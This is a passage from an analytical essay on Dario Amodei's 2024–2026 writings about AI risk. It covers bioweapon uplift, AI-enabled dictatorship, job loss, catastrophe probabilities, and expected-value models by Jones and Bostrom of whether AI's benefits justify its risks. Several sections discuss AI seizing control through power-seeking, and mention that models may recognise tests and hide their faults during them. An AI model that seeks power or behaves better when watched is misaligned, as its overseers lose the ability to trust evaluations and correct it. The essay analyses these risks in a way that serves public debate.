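Amodei fears that AI will help terrorists make a plague by letting a "disturbed loner" do what now takes a virologist with a PhD. The work currently requires years of training in biology, which people who want to kill large numbers of strangers rarely have the discipline to complete. Those who do complete it usually have careers and a lot to lose.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in 100,000 has the skill to make a plague. If the two traits were independent, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08 in a world of eight billion. If AI gave everyone the skill, there would be 8,000 such people, and safeguards that stopped 99.9 percent of them would leave eight.

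No one knows how many people would attempt a biological attack, and Amodei takes seriously the possibility that very few would, since an attack takes months of patient work and may well infect the attacker. He would bet against an immediate attack once many people are able to carry one out, but over several years and millions of potential attackers he sees a serious risk, with deaths "potentially in the millions or more". By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. A tiny chance is still tiny when doubled, so this is more a warning about future models than evidence of present danger.

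The overlap with medicine is clearest in his example of mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms that mirror each other, but living things generally use only one. Mirror-image molecules might make medicines that last longer in the body. But a complete mirror-image bacterium might be indigestible to every existing organism and, in the worst case, crowd out all life on Earth. Scientists who studied the danger in 2024 thought such bacteria could plausibly exist in "one to few decades". If AI speeds up biology tenfold, as Amodei forecast, ten to thirty years of work would take one to three. He doesn't make this calculation himself, but he says a sufficiently powerful AI might discover how to make them much sooner.

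His forecast for infectious disease seems to conflict with this. In 2024 he predicted reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infections, but in January he expected little from defenses against artificial ones. The forecasts differ partly because a pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. Timing probably explains the rest. Cures must pass clinical trials and reach patients, so in 2024 he allowed 5 to 10 years for them after powerful AI arrives. A terrorist also needs time in a laboratory but doesn't need a regulator's approval. The most dangerous years may therefore come before the best medicines are available, and a catastrophe in those years would also prevent people from getting the cures.

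Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models it accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users, and a competitor could legally save that money by not running one. Companies that make DNA to order also screen orders poorly. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

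### Stronger democracies and permanent dictatorships

Dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit. He describes swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that reads all electronic communication and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and AI companions that spend years shaping a person's opinions. An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could plan the whole strategy. He also worries that the country leading in AI could use it to build better AI and pull further ahead, until the others could no longer defend themselves. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, because its AI might find the submarines that carry them.

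In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI might help dictators more than democrats. In January 2026 he went further, writing that an AI-enabled totalitarian state "may even be the default outcome within China". China has about a sixth of the world's population, so it would be odd to call a future that includes this outcome a complete success.

Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI and to arm themselves with it, but he now ranks them second on his list of potential abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party. AI companies come fourth, behind undemocratic countries with large data centers. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him, and suggests a company could use its products to brainwash its customers. Zvi found it "curious" that the companies ranked so low. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic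 adversaries". This clearly forbids mass surveillance of citizens, but he finds the line much harder to draw for autonomous weapons, because Ukraine or Taiwan might need them.

The closing section of the January essay reveals a problem with his 2024 advice to concentrate on reducing risks, because reducing one risk can increase another. Amodei says that taking time to make AI safe conflicts with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, and that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Suppose a year's delay cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 6 percent but raised the chance of a worldwide dictatorship from 5 to 9 percent. The delay would not reduce the overall risk. This tradeoff is one reason he still wants to deny China chips, to give democracies time to be careful. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)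 quotes him in Davos comparing such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

### Plenty and displacement

Fortune (2026) noted that the headlines centered on Amodei's 2025 forecast, repeated in the essay, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He had made the same forecast in Davos the week before, but President Trump's speech there drew most of the attention.

Amodei uses farming to explain the prediction. When machines do 90 percent of a farmer's work, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and wages may rise. When machines do almost everything, farm jobs disappear and people move to factories and later to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern, because it is advancing too fast for people to retrain and can learn the new jobs too. It also seems to be working its way up from the less able workers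 in each field to the more able. A worker can change profession but can't easily become more intelligent, so Amodei fears a permanent underclass.

Economists often reply that people will still have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, its lead will be smaller at some, and people can specialize in those. Amodei relied on this argument for the short run in 2024. In January 2026 he objected that if AI is thousands of times more productive, people's wages for those tasks could be very low, and the trouble of dealing with a human might outweigh the value of the work. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was more relaxed when he shared the stage with Amodei in Davos. He expected new and perhaps more meaningful jobs over the next five years, but called the period after AI matches human abilities "uncharted territory" (World Economic Forum transcript).

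In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei puts the value of all labor at $60 trillion a year and imagines a company whose AI does a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price. The company earns $3 trillion, and its customers save $12 trillion on work that used to cost $15 trillion. Those savings are the abundance he promised in 2024. But the $15 trillion was workers' wages. If those workers find no other work, they lose $3 trillion more than the customers gain, and that difference goes to the company. Society as a whole is no poorer in this example, and could be much richer if the former workers did something else useful or if cheap labor led people to produce more. Whether the former workers share in the gains depends on taxes and philanthropy.

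Amodei recommends both philanthropy and taxation. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and he tells billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He regards all of his economic proposals as ways to buy time.

### Whether rapid medical progress is itself a danger

The first example in Amodei's section on indirect effects is "rapid advances in biology." On a quick reading, this seems to reverse the 2024 essay by treating its compressed century as a threat.

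Amodei's claim is more limited. He supposes that people have dealt with the other four risks and are beginning to enjoy the benefits, and he calls a century of progress in a decade "hugely positive for the world". He then mentions a much longer human lifespan, higher intelligence, radical changes to human biology, and digital copies of human minds. These would be large, very fast changes, and he says they could be good if people handle them responsibly. His one example of how they could go "very wrong" is an attempt to make people smarter that also makes them unstable or hungry for power. He doesn't list cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease or infections as a danger.

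Zvi mocks this passage as more like science fiction than anything prominent pessimists have said. He points out that in stories, anyone who seeks an unnatural benefit suffers terribly for it, and that people tell such stories partly to console themselves for growing old and dying. His point about the general suspicion of longer lives is fair, but he misattributes to Amodei the idea that extending lifespan might make people unstable. In the essay, instability is a side effect of raising intelligence, which is an ordinary medical worry because drugs that act on the brain often affect mood.

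A doubled lifespan would cause problems that Amodei leaves out, such as dictators who rule for a century. Many autocracies have loosened only after an old ruler died, so medical success combined with political failure would be worse than Amodei suggests in either essay. Even so, a longer life would benefit almost everyone who got one.

The other indirect effects he describes have little to do with medicine. AI might found a new religion, or watch people constantly and tell them what to do and say, so that they have good lives without freedom or pride in what they achieve. Companies could bring this about by selling people something they agreed to buy. His 2024 essay presented market forces as the main source of the benefits, so this risk is new. He repeats his 2024 answer about purpose.

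### "Our odds are good"

Amodei gives no probability of catastrophe anywhere in the January essay, including its 46 footnotes. It contains plenty of percentages, but they refer to such things as jobs, economic growth and the cost of safeguards. The only "25%" is the market share of the imaginary AI company. He does describe the odds in words:

| Subject | What Amodei writes |
|---|---|
| The risks as a whole | "our odds are good", if people "act decisively and carefully" |
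| Doom as a certainty | A "false and self-fulfilling belief" |
| Misalignment | Not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but "a real risk with a measurable probability" |
| A major biological attack | A "serious risk" over a few years |
| Efforts to understand and steer AI | A "good chance" that they succeed in time to matter |

He also warns that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these phrases. Readers can still compare them with the 25 percent he gave on stage in September.

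A 25 percent chance of disaster leaves three-to-one odds of avoiding it. Whether those odds are good depends on the stakes, since most people would accept them in a bet but not on a flight. His rejection of "probable" doesn't rule out 25 percent either, because the word usually means more likely than not. In Davos he similarly described doomerism as the view that disaster is certain or "the most likely outcome", and someone who puts the chance at 25 percent believes neither. The two statements are consistent mainly because one of them is vague enough to fit 10 percent or 40 percent just as well.

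Amodei writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, whereas his September figure came without a condition. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if governments and companies act as he recommends and 40 percent if they don't. If there is an even chance that they will, the overall risk is 25 percent. Later in the essay he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals. If that lowered the chance of decisive action to 30 percent, the overall risk would rise to 31 percent, and he could still truthfully say that the odds are good if people act.

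Five separate dangers also add up quickly. If they are independent and equally likely, a probability of about 5.6 percent each gives a 25 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, and 10 percent each gives 41 percent. Amodei presumably doesn't count every case of economic disruption as a catastrophe, because he thinks severe disruption is likely. If only the first three risks count, each could be about 9 percent for the same 25 percent total. These are modest probabilities for dangers that he describes over dozens of pages, so someone can be alarmed by each danger and still expect to survive them all.

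"Measurable" is the least convincing word in the table. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but Amodei says models may recognize tests and behave better in them. Nobody knows how to turn such results into the probability that a much more capable model will try to take over the world. He probably meant only that the probability is too large to ignore.

### The pessimists' case

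According to Amodei, pessimists argue that an AI trained to pursue many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, will learn to seek power in general because power helps with nearly all of them. They expect it to eventually seize control from humans. Amodei calls this a vague argument that people mistake for proof. He says it assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models have absorbed a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text.

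Zvi calls this a "clear" strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, who says the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers on AI risk use the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is simple, but one that also wanted staples and a hundred other things would have the same reason to take control of the world's resources. Zvi adds that power is useful to an agent with almost any ethical outlook, including one based on virtue or on following rules.

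The pessimists are right about the number of goals, and Amodei should have stated their view better. His evidence from real models still gives his view some support, because his objection was also about how an AI pursues its goals. An accountant may know that robbing a bank would pay better than accounting and never consider doing it. Perhaps training can similarly produce an AI that knows power would be useful but doesn't think about seizing it when asked for a spreadsheet. Zvi expects sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" such humanlike habits and act in whatever way works best. Competition might also favor developers whose systems have fewer scruples. Nobody has observed an AI as advanced as the ones they are arguing about, so evidence from current models can't settle the question.

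Amodei and the pessimists disagree more about how likely catastrophe is than about whether there is a danger. He accepts a "more moderate" version of their view, in which intelligent, persistent and poorly controlled systems are a recipe for "existential danger" even if nobody can predict exactly how things go wrong. His estimate of 10 to 25 percent is reasonable if power-seeking is one possible personality among many, as he believes, but much too low if every sufficiently capable system tends toward it, as the pessimists believe.

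Zvi also complains that "autonomy risks" sounds "very nice and civilized", and that Amodei should say "everyone dies". This is a fair criticism of the label but less fair to the text, which mentions AI exterminating humanity three times in one paragraph. A stronger criticism is that Amodei treats the country of geniuses as though its size and intelligence would stay fixed while governments worked out a policy. Fifty million geniuses would immediately start work on something smarter. Amodei acknowledges this when he discusses AI that builds its successor, but most of his remedies are for the first generation. He could reply that people have to deal with that generation before the next, and that a trustworthy first generation would help.

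Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Zvi quotes, accuses AI companies of reversing the burden of proof. He argues that they ought to show that their work won't destroy the world, but instead they demand proof that it will before they change course. In the January essay, Amodei does ask for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before governments take much more drastic action, and he expects transparency laws to produce it. But the evidence may not arrive in time if models can hide their faults during tests, and his own account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to worry about this.

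### A lawyer's calmer reading

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, reviewed the essay for the legal website Lawfare on the day it appeared. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) begins with Amodei's policy principles and says very little about whether AI might kill anyone. He welcomes the advice to avoid doomerism, admit uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible", and contrasts it with state bills that would make chatbots remind users every hour that they are talking to an AI. He also wants Amodei to distinguish powerful AI more clearly from what he calls "Boring AI", so that legislators don't regulate ordinary software as if it were powerful AI.

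This last suggestion is sensible, but Frazier makes Amodei sound calmer than he is. Frazier cites him to support the view that businesses will adopt AI much more slowly than doomers suggest, and gives the "immediate demise of entire jobs" as an example of exaggeration. Amodei does say that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but he adds that slow adoption will "merely buy us time", that he isn't confident it will be slow, and that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear within five years. Frazier also wants governments to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks", whereas Amodei thinks a "credible risk" is enough to justify heavy costs for Anthropic, and that the time for specific laws on biological weapons may be close.

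Zvi and Frazier could each find support in the same essay. Amodei describes extreme dangers but proposes mostly mild remedies, such as disclosure rules that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Export controls are the main exception. This mismatch can make the remedies seem feeble or the dangers seem overstated. His explanation is that he expects extreme proposals to cause a political backlash and thinks nobody can stop AI or slow it down much.

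### What changed between the essays

The January essay differs from the 2024 one mostly in emphasis. Amodei uses the same definition of AI, still hopes for the same medical progress, and in 2024 had already named dictatorship and the end of paid work as problems. He also cites his 2024 estimate that economies might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, this time to ask who would get the money. Most of the new essay is about dangers that the first covered in a few paragraphs, and it gives only a few sentences to the cures that had a long chapter in the first.

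Some of Amodei's views did develop. He now treats ordinary commerce as a possible source of harm, and he includes democratic governments and his own industry among those who might seize power. He also thinks the danger is nearer, writing that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A danger can come closer without becoming more likely, but having less time for interpretability and the other defenses would raise the risk unless they had improved just as quickly. Amodei reports that both the danger and the defenses have advanced but doesn't say which has advanced faster, so the essay gives no good reason to raise or lower his 25 percent estimate.

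## Early 2026: whether the promised benefits can justify the risk

Someone who believes in both a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and the promised cures still has to decide whether to build the technology. The (1 − p)G calculation can't answer that question, because it assumes that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If humanity could still refuse, it would have to weigh a gamble on much longer and richer lives against the lives people have now.

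### Trading 40 years for a chance of 110

A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 without AI has 40 years left. If AI goes well and lets her live to 150, as Amodei forecast in 2024, she has 110 years left, and if it goes badly she has none. If p is the probability that it goes badly, her expected remaining life with AI is (1 − p) × 110 years. That is more than 40 as long as p is below 1 − 40/110, or about 64 percent. By this calculation, a 25 percent risk is easily worth taking.

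The calculation is crude because it treats catastrophe as everyone's immediate death, which is much narrower than what Amodei seems to mean by things going "really, really badly". It also depends heavily on the doubled lifespan, the weakest of his health forecasts. If medicine cured the major diseases but nobody slowed aging, and she lived to 110, the limit would fall to 43 percent. If AI gave her only ten extra years, the limit would be 20 percent, and she should refuse a 25 percent risk. AI would have to add at least 13 years to her life to offset a risk that high.

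### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The simple case leaves out that people also value getting richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used two models to weigh both wealth and longer lives against the risk of extinction.

In the simpler model, an AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it runs, and society has to decide when to switch it off. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of consumption. The AI adds 10 percent, so society should start using it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.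 If the risk is 2 percent a year, the loss is already 12 percent at the start, so society should never use it. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1 and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and would have faced a 4 percent risk of extinction.

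Jones's other model is closer to Amodei's situation. Society faces a single gamble: either AI kills everyone at once, or growth rises permanently from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. AI may also halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction that society should accept:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption only | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
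|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7 percent risk, because more consumption can raise the value of a year of life only so far. In Jones's units, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would also bring people part of that gain without AI. The gain from longer life has no such ceiling, since each extra year adds a full year's value. With doubled life expectancy and no extra growth, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longevity.

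Amodei's 25 percent risk is several times too high to accept if AI only makes people richer, unless γ is close to 1, and just low enough if AI also doubles their lifespans. The demographers' calculations suggested that curing most major causes of death would raise life expectancy from about 75 to about 110, an increase of 47 percent. With that percentage increase, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model is about 20 percent for γ of 2 and 18 percent for γ of 3, both below Amodei's figure. On these assumptions, someone who believes the forecasts for cancer and Alzheimer's disease but not the lifespan of 150 should turn down the gamble.

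Jones's limits apply to extinction, but Amodei's 25 percent covers more than that. If extinction made up only half of it and the rest were disasters that people could recover from, the gamble would be easier to justify. Jones also warns that his models leave out a lot, including the possibility that society might do best to delay the AI while researchers make it safer.

### Bostrom and the risky operation

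The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long that delay should be. He concludes that even very high risks can be worth taking, which surprised some readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. He cites Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as one of his sources for the medical advances AI could bring.

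Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence now rather than never increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, which is still above Amodei's figure.

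These numbers are based on the assumption that people value every year equally. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he allows for this, using a value from health economics research, the best delays get somewhat longer but the overall pattern stays the same.

His main model lets developers wait. While they do, people go on dying, but safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

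t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, developers should launch at once. Bostrom gives results for an initial risk of 20 percent, and his formula can also be applied to Amodei's 25 percent:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay at 20 percent (Bostrom) | Best delay at 25 percent | Remaining risk after the delay at 25 percent |
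|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 2.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1 percent |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and need not last long if it is very fast. At an initial risk of 25 percent, developers should launch immediately if research reduces the risk by less than about 7 percent a year. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the delay grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to zero.

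Bostrom then considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working system, because they can study it and use it in their work. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and then more slowly. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause at that point ranges from nothing to about 16 months. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to get to a capable system quickly and then be ready to stop briefly before deploying it widely.

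This resembles Amodei's 2025 hope that democracies could gain a lead of one or two years and spend part of it on interpretability. Bostrom also likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader's advantage is currently only a few months. He considers longer, government-imposed pauses more dangerous because work might move to military programs or less scrupulous countries, computing hardware might keep improving until progress resumed with a sudden jump, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Because of these complications, he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

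Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized the paper's argument as a case for going ahead. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for faster AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In Bostrom's model, a man his age should be more eager than most for an early launch, so Häggström's disagreement with Bostrom is evidently not just about the calculations.

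### What a year of waiting has to buy

A simpler calculation can show whether a short delay is worthwhile. Let m be the share of people who die in a year, and let d be the reduction in the risk, p, from a year of safety work. If developers launch now, each person has a 1 − p chance of getting the benefits. If they wait a year, the chance is (1 − m)(1 − p + d), because the person has to survive the year first. Waiting is better if d is greater than m(1 − p)/(1 − m), or about m(1 − p) when m is small.

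At 170,000 deaths a day, m is about 0.8 percent. With p at 25 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. This threshold is slightly lower than the three-quarters of a point in the earlier reply to Andreessen, because people who die during the wait would have benefited only if AI had gone well.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent gives a much higher threshold of 1.9 points. He chose that rate because, if constant, it produces an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies 200 million deaths a year at the start, more than three times the real number. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, replacing 2.5 percent with 0.8 percent in his formula lengthens the best delay at Amodei's 25 percent from 2.8 years to almost 13. This overstates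 the best delay, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right answer is probably still much longer than Bostrom's.

Nobody knows how much risk a year of research would remove, but the six-tenths of a point needed to justify a year's delay is a small reduction to expect if the research is useful at all. In the invented example from 2025, the risk was 10 percent if interpretability matured in time and 35 percent if it didn't. If two extra years raised the chance of its maturing in time by 20 points, they would cut the overall risk by 5 points, while the harm from the delay would be equivalent to about 1.2 points of risk. Anyone who believes Amodei's account of how poorly people understand these systems should therefore want powerful AI to arrive somewhat later, even if they care only about people alive today and are impatient for the cures.

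### Future generations and consent

Counting only existing people favors haste. If extinction also matters because future people will never live, each percentage point of risk does more harm, while a year's delay does future people almost none. Suppose ten future people depend on our survival for every person alive now, and each counts equally. A year's wait would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. He set that perspective aside in the 2026 paper and said that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could choose a timeline. Discussing the paper on the website LessWrong, he defended the person-affecting view as one component of "a more plausible complex view" of ethics.

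Jones gets a stranger result when he puts more weight on the future. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, as one would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too and Jones adds up the value of all their lives. With a constant number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population. If the number of births halved instead, the population would stay the same size and most of that gain would disappear. A result that depends so much on the birth rate is a poor reason to accept a 90 percent chance of extinction.

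Consent is a separate problem, because a heart patient can decide for herself whether to have surgery, but a few AI companies would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of p(doom). Those people wouldn't all make the same choice. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent to maximize her expected years, while a 10-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent. At a 25 percent risk, only the 80-year-old should accept. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and adds that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

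He could also reply that nobody consents to delay. A woman with terminal cancer may want powerful AI as soon as possible, and a moratorium would take that chance away without her consent. This is a reasonable reply, but most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and a developer who causes a catastrophe kills people who would otherwise have lived. Societies do impose some risks on people who object, such as road traffic, but usually through governments that voters can remove. The lack of consent suggests that a company shouldn't decide alone to build powerful AI, however good its calculations are, though it doesn't show that nobody should ever build it.

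### Cures from narrower AI

All these models assume that the cures require the dangerous kind of AI. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, both of the Future of Life Institute, deny this. A month after Amodei's first essay, Tegmark told a conference in Lisbon that "tool AI" could create an inspiring future and that artificial general intelligence is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people, and building powerful, trustworthy tools instead. AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) reports that their colleague Emilia Javorsky criticized the promise to cure cancer in particular.

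Amodei's powerful AI combines the three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. If a system without one of them could produce the same medical advances, the expected-value case for building powerful AI would fail, because there would be no reason to take the extra risk.

The tools don't have to be as good as powerful AI to be the better choice. Suppose they carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe (a figure invented for illustration) instead of 25 percent. They are then preferable if they deliver at least 77 percent of the benefits, since 0.98 × 0.77 is about 0.75. If they would eventually deliver all of the benefits but more slowly, the longest acceptable delay is about 33 years at a constant death rate of 0.8 percent a year, or 11 years at Bostrom's 2.5 percent. Delays of that length would be acceptable even to people who ignore future generations.

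Amodei's answer is the "virtual biologist" from his 2024 essay, on which his tenfold acceleration depends. The mixed record of AI-designed drugs gives him some support, since those drugs came from narrower systems, but his own list of limiting factors supports Tegmark's argument. If cells, patients and regulators mostly determine the pace of research, a virtual biologist has less of an advantage over a human biologist with good software.

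Aguirre goes too far in the chapter *Engineering the future*, where he offers "all of the benefits without the risks". Keeping AI under human control does little to prevent misuse, since a tool good enough to compress decades of biology could probably also help design a pathogen. Stopping at tools would also be hard in practice when companies can make more money by connecting them into an autonomous system.

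Bostrom notes that people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence if earlier forms of AI produced an anti-aging breakthrough. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could postpone superintelligence for 50 years and face a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. This suggests trying first to get as much medicine as possible out of narrower systems. If that works, people can wait longer for superintelligence, and even if it fails, developers will have had more time for safety research.

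### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic admits that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls this "a calculated bet". Its reply to people who would rather nobody built powerful AI is that, if the technology "is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

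If Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would take its place, and the risk might rise from 25 to 27 percent rather than fall to zero. Anthropic's bet is therefore justified if the world is safer with the company than without it, whether or not AI cures any diseases.

For the same reason, the defense works at any level of risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 90 percent with Anthropic and 92 percent without it, the argument for building would be just as good. The defense therefore sets no level of risk at which the company should stop. Anthropic did say in 2023 that it would warn the world if safety turned out to be impossible, but that commitment doesn't follow from the bet.

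The bet depends first on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticizes the claim that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It argues that this makes the technology seem inevitable and relieves governments of responsibility, and points out that the US government has been speeding up the race by investing in AI and not regulating it enough. Companies can also make the premise true by believing it. Four companies might each be willing to stop if the other three did. If each expects the others to go ahead, all four will, and each will have been right. No one company could then prevent powerful AI by stopping, but the four together could, and so could a government with the power to stop them all.

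People who think even a government couldn't stop powerful AI usually cite competition with China. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark attacks Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead, arguing that if the United States races China to build such systems, "the only winners will be machines". His argument assumes that neither country could control what it built. If he is right, both governments have a selfish reason to stop. But they have to believe it, and each has to be able to check that the other has stopped, so Tegmark hasn't shown that powerful AI is avoidable in practice.

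Anthropic also has to be, and remain, more careful than the companies it would leave the field to. It says that commercial success is central to its mission because the money pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. This may well be true, but nearly anything that makes Anthropic richer can then count as serving the mission, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it earns money for the sake of safety or only talks about safety. Frazier, who generally admires Amodei, advises policymakers to keep some skepticism because the company's soaring valuation may affect Amodei's analysis.

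Even a careful company can increase the risk by speeding everyone up. Suppose Anthropic's competition brings powerful AI forward by a year, and that a year of safety research would have reduced the risk by 3 percentage points. For people alive today, getting the benefits a year earlier would justify about 0.6 points of added risk. Anthropic's research, example and lobbying would then have to reduce the risk by 2.4 points to break even, or by almost the full 3 if future generations count. The company has published no estimate of how much it speeds up AI or how much its work reduces the risk, so no public calculation yet supports calling its approach "calculated".

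The bet is still reasonable for someone who is confident that others will go ahead. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI quite differently. A company that believes this should try to keep others from going ahead regardless, by supporting rules that would hold back both its competitors and itself. Amodei's calls later in 2026 for a slower pace are a test of whether Anthropic is doing this.

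## June to December 2026: binding rules, slower development and the charge of marketing

In June 2026, five months after his essay on AI's risks, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued for laws that could keep a dangerous model off the market. Until then he had mostly asked governments to make AI companies disclose what they were doing. In September he called for slower AI development, and in November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he announced that the company had delayed its next model.

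### Stricter rules for AI

Anthropic had supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the most important risks. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at attacking computer systems. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of one of his interviews, reports that Mythos found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

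Amodei wants governments to treat the most advanced models as they treat airplanes. An independent tester would check every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release, but only because of one of those dangers. He adds that later systems may be more like nuclear material and would then need much tighter rules.

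In January, Amodei had said that stronger government action would require stronger evidence of danger, and by June he thought that evidence existed. His change in policy therefore followed a rule he had already announced. The June proposal had an obvious gap, because blocking a release does not stop a model from causing harm inside the company that built it. By November he wanted governments to be able to block internal training and use as well.

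### Faster approval for new drugs

Amodei wants nearly the reverse for medicine. He worries more about regulators slowing the uses of AI, such as new drugs, than about them missing important risks. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process in the United States or Europe, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often aren't safe. If AI produces many more candidates, he expects them to "simply jam or overload this system".

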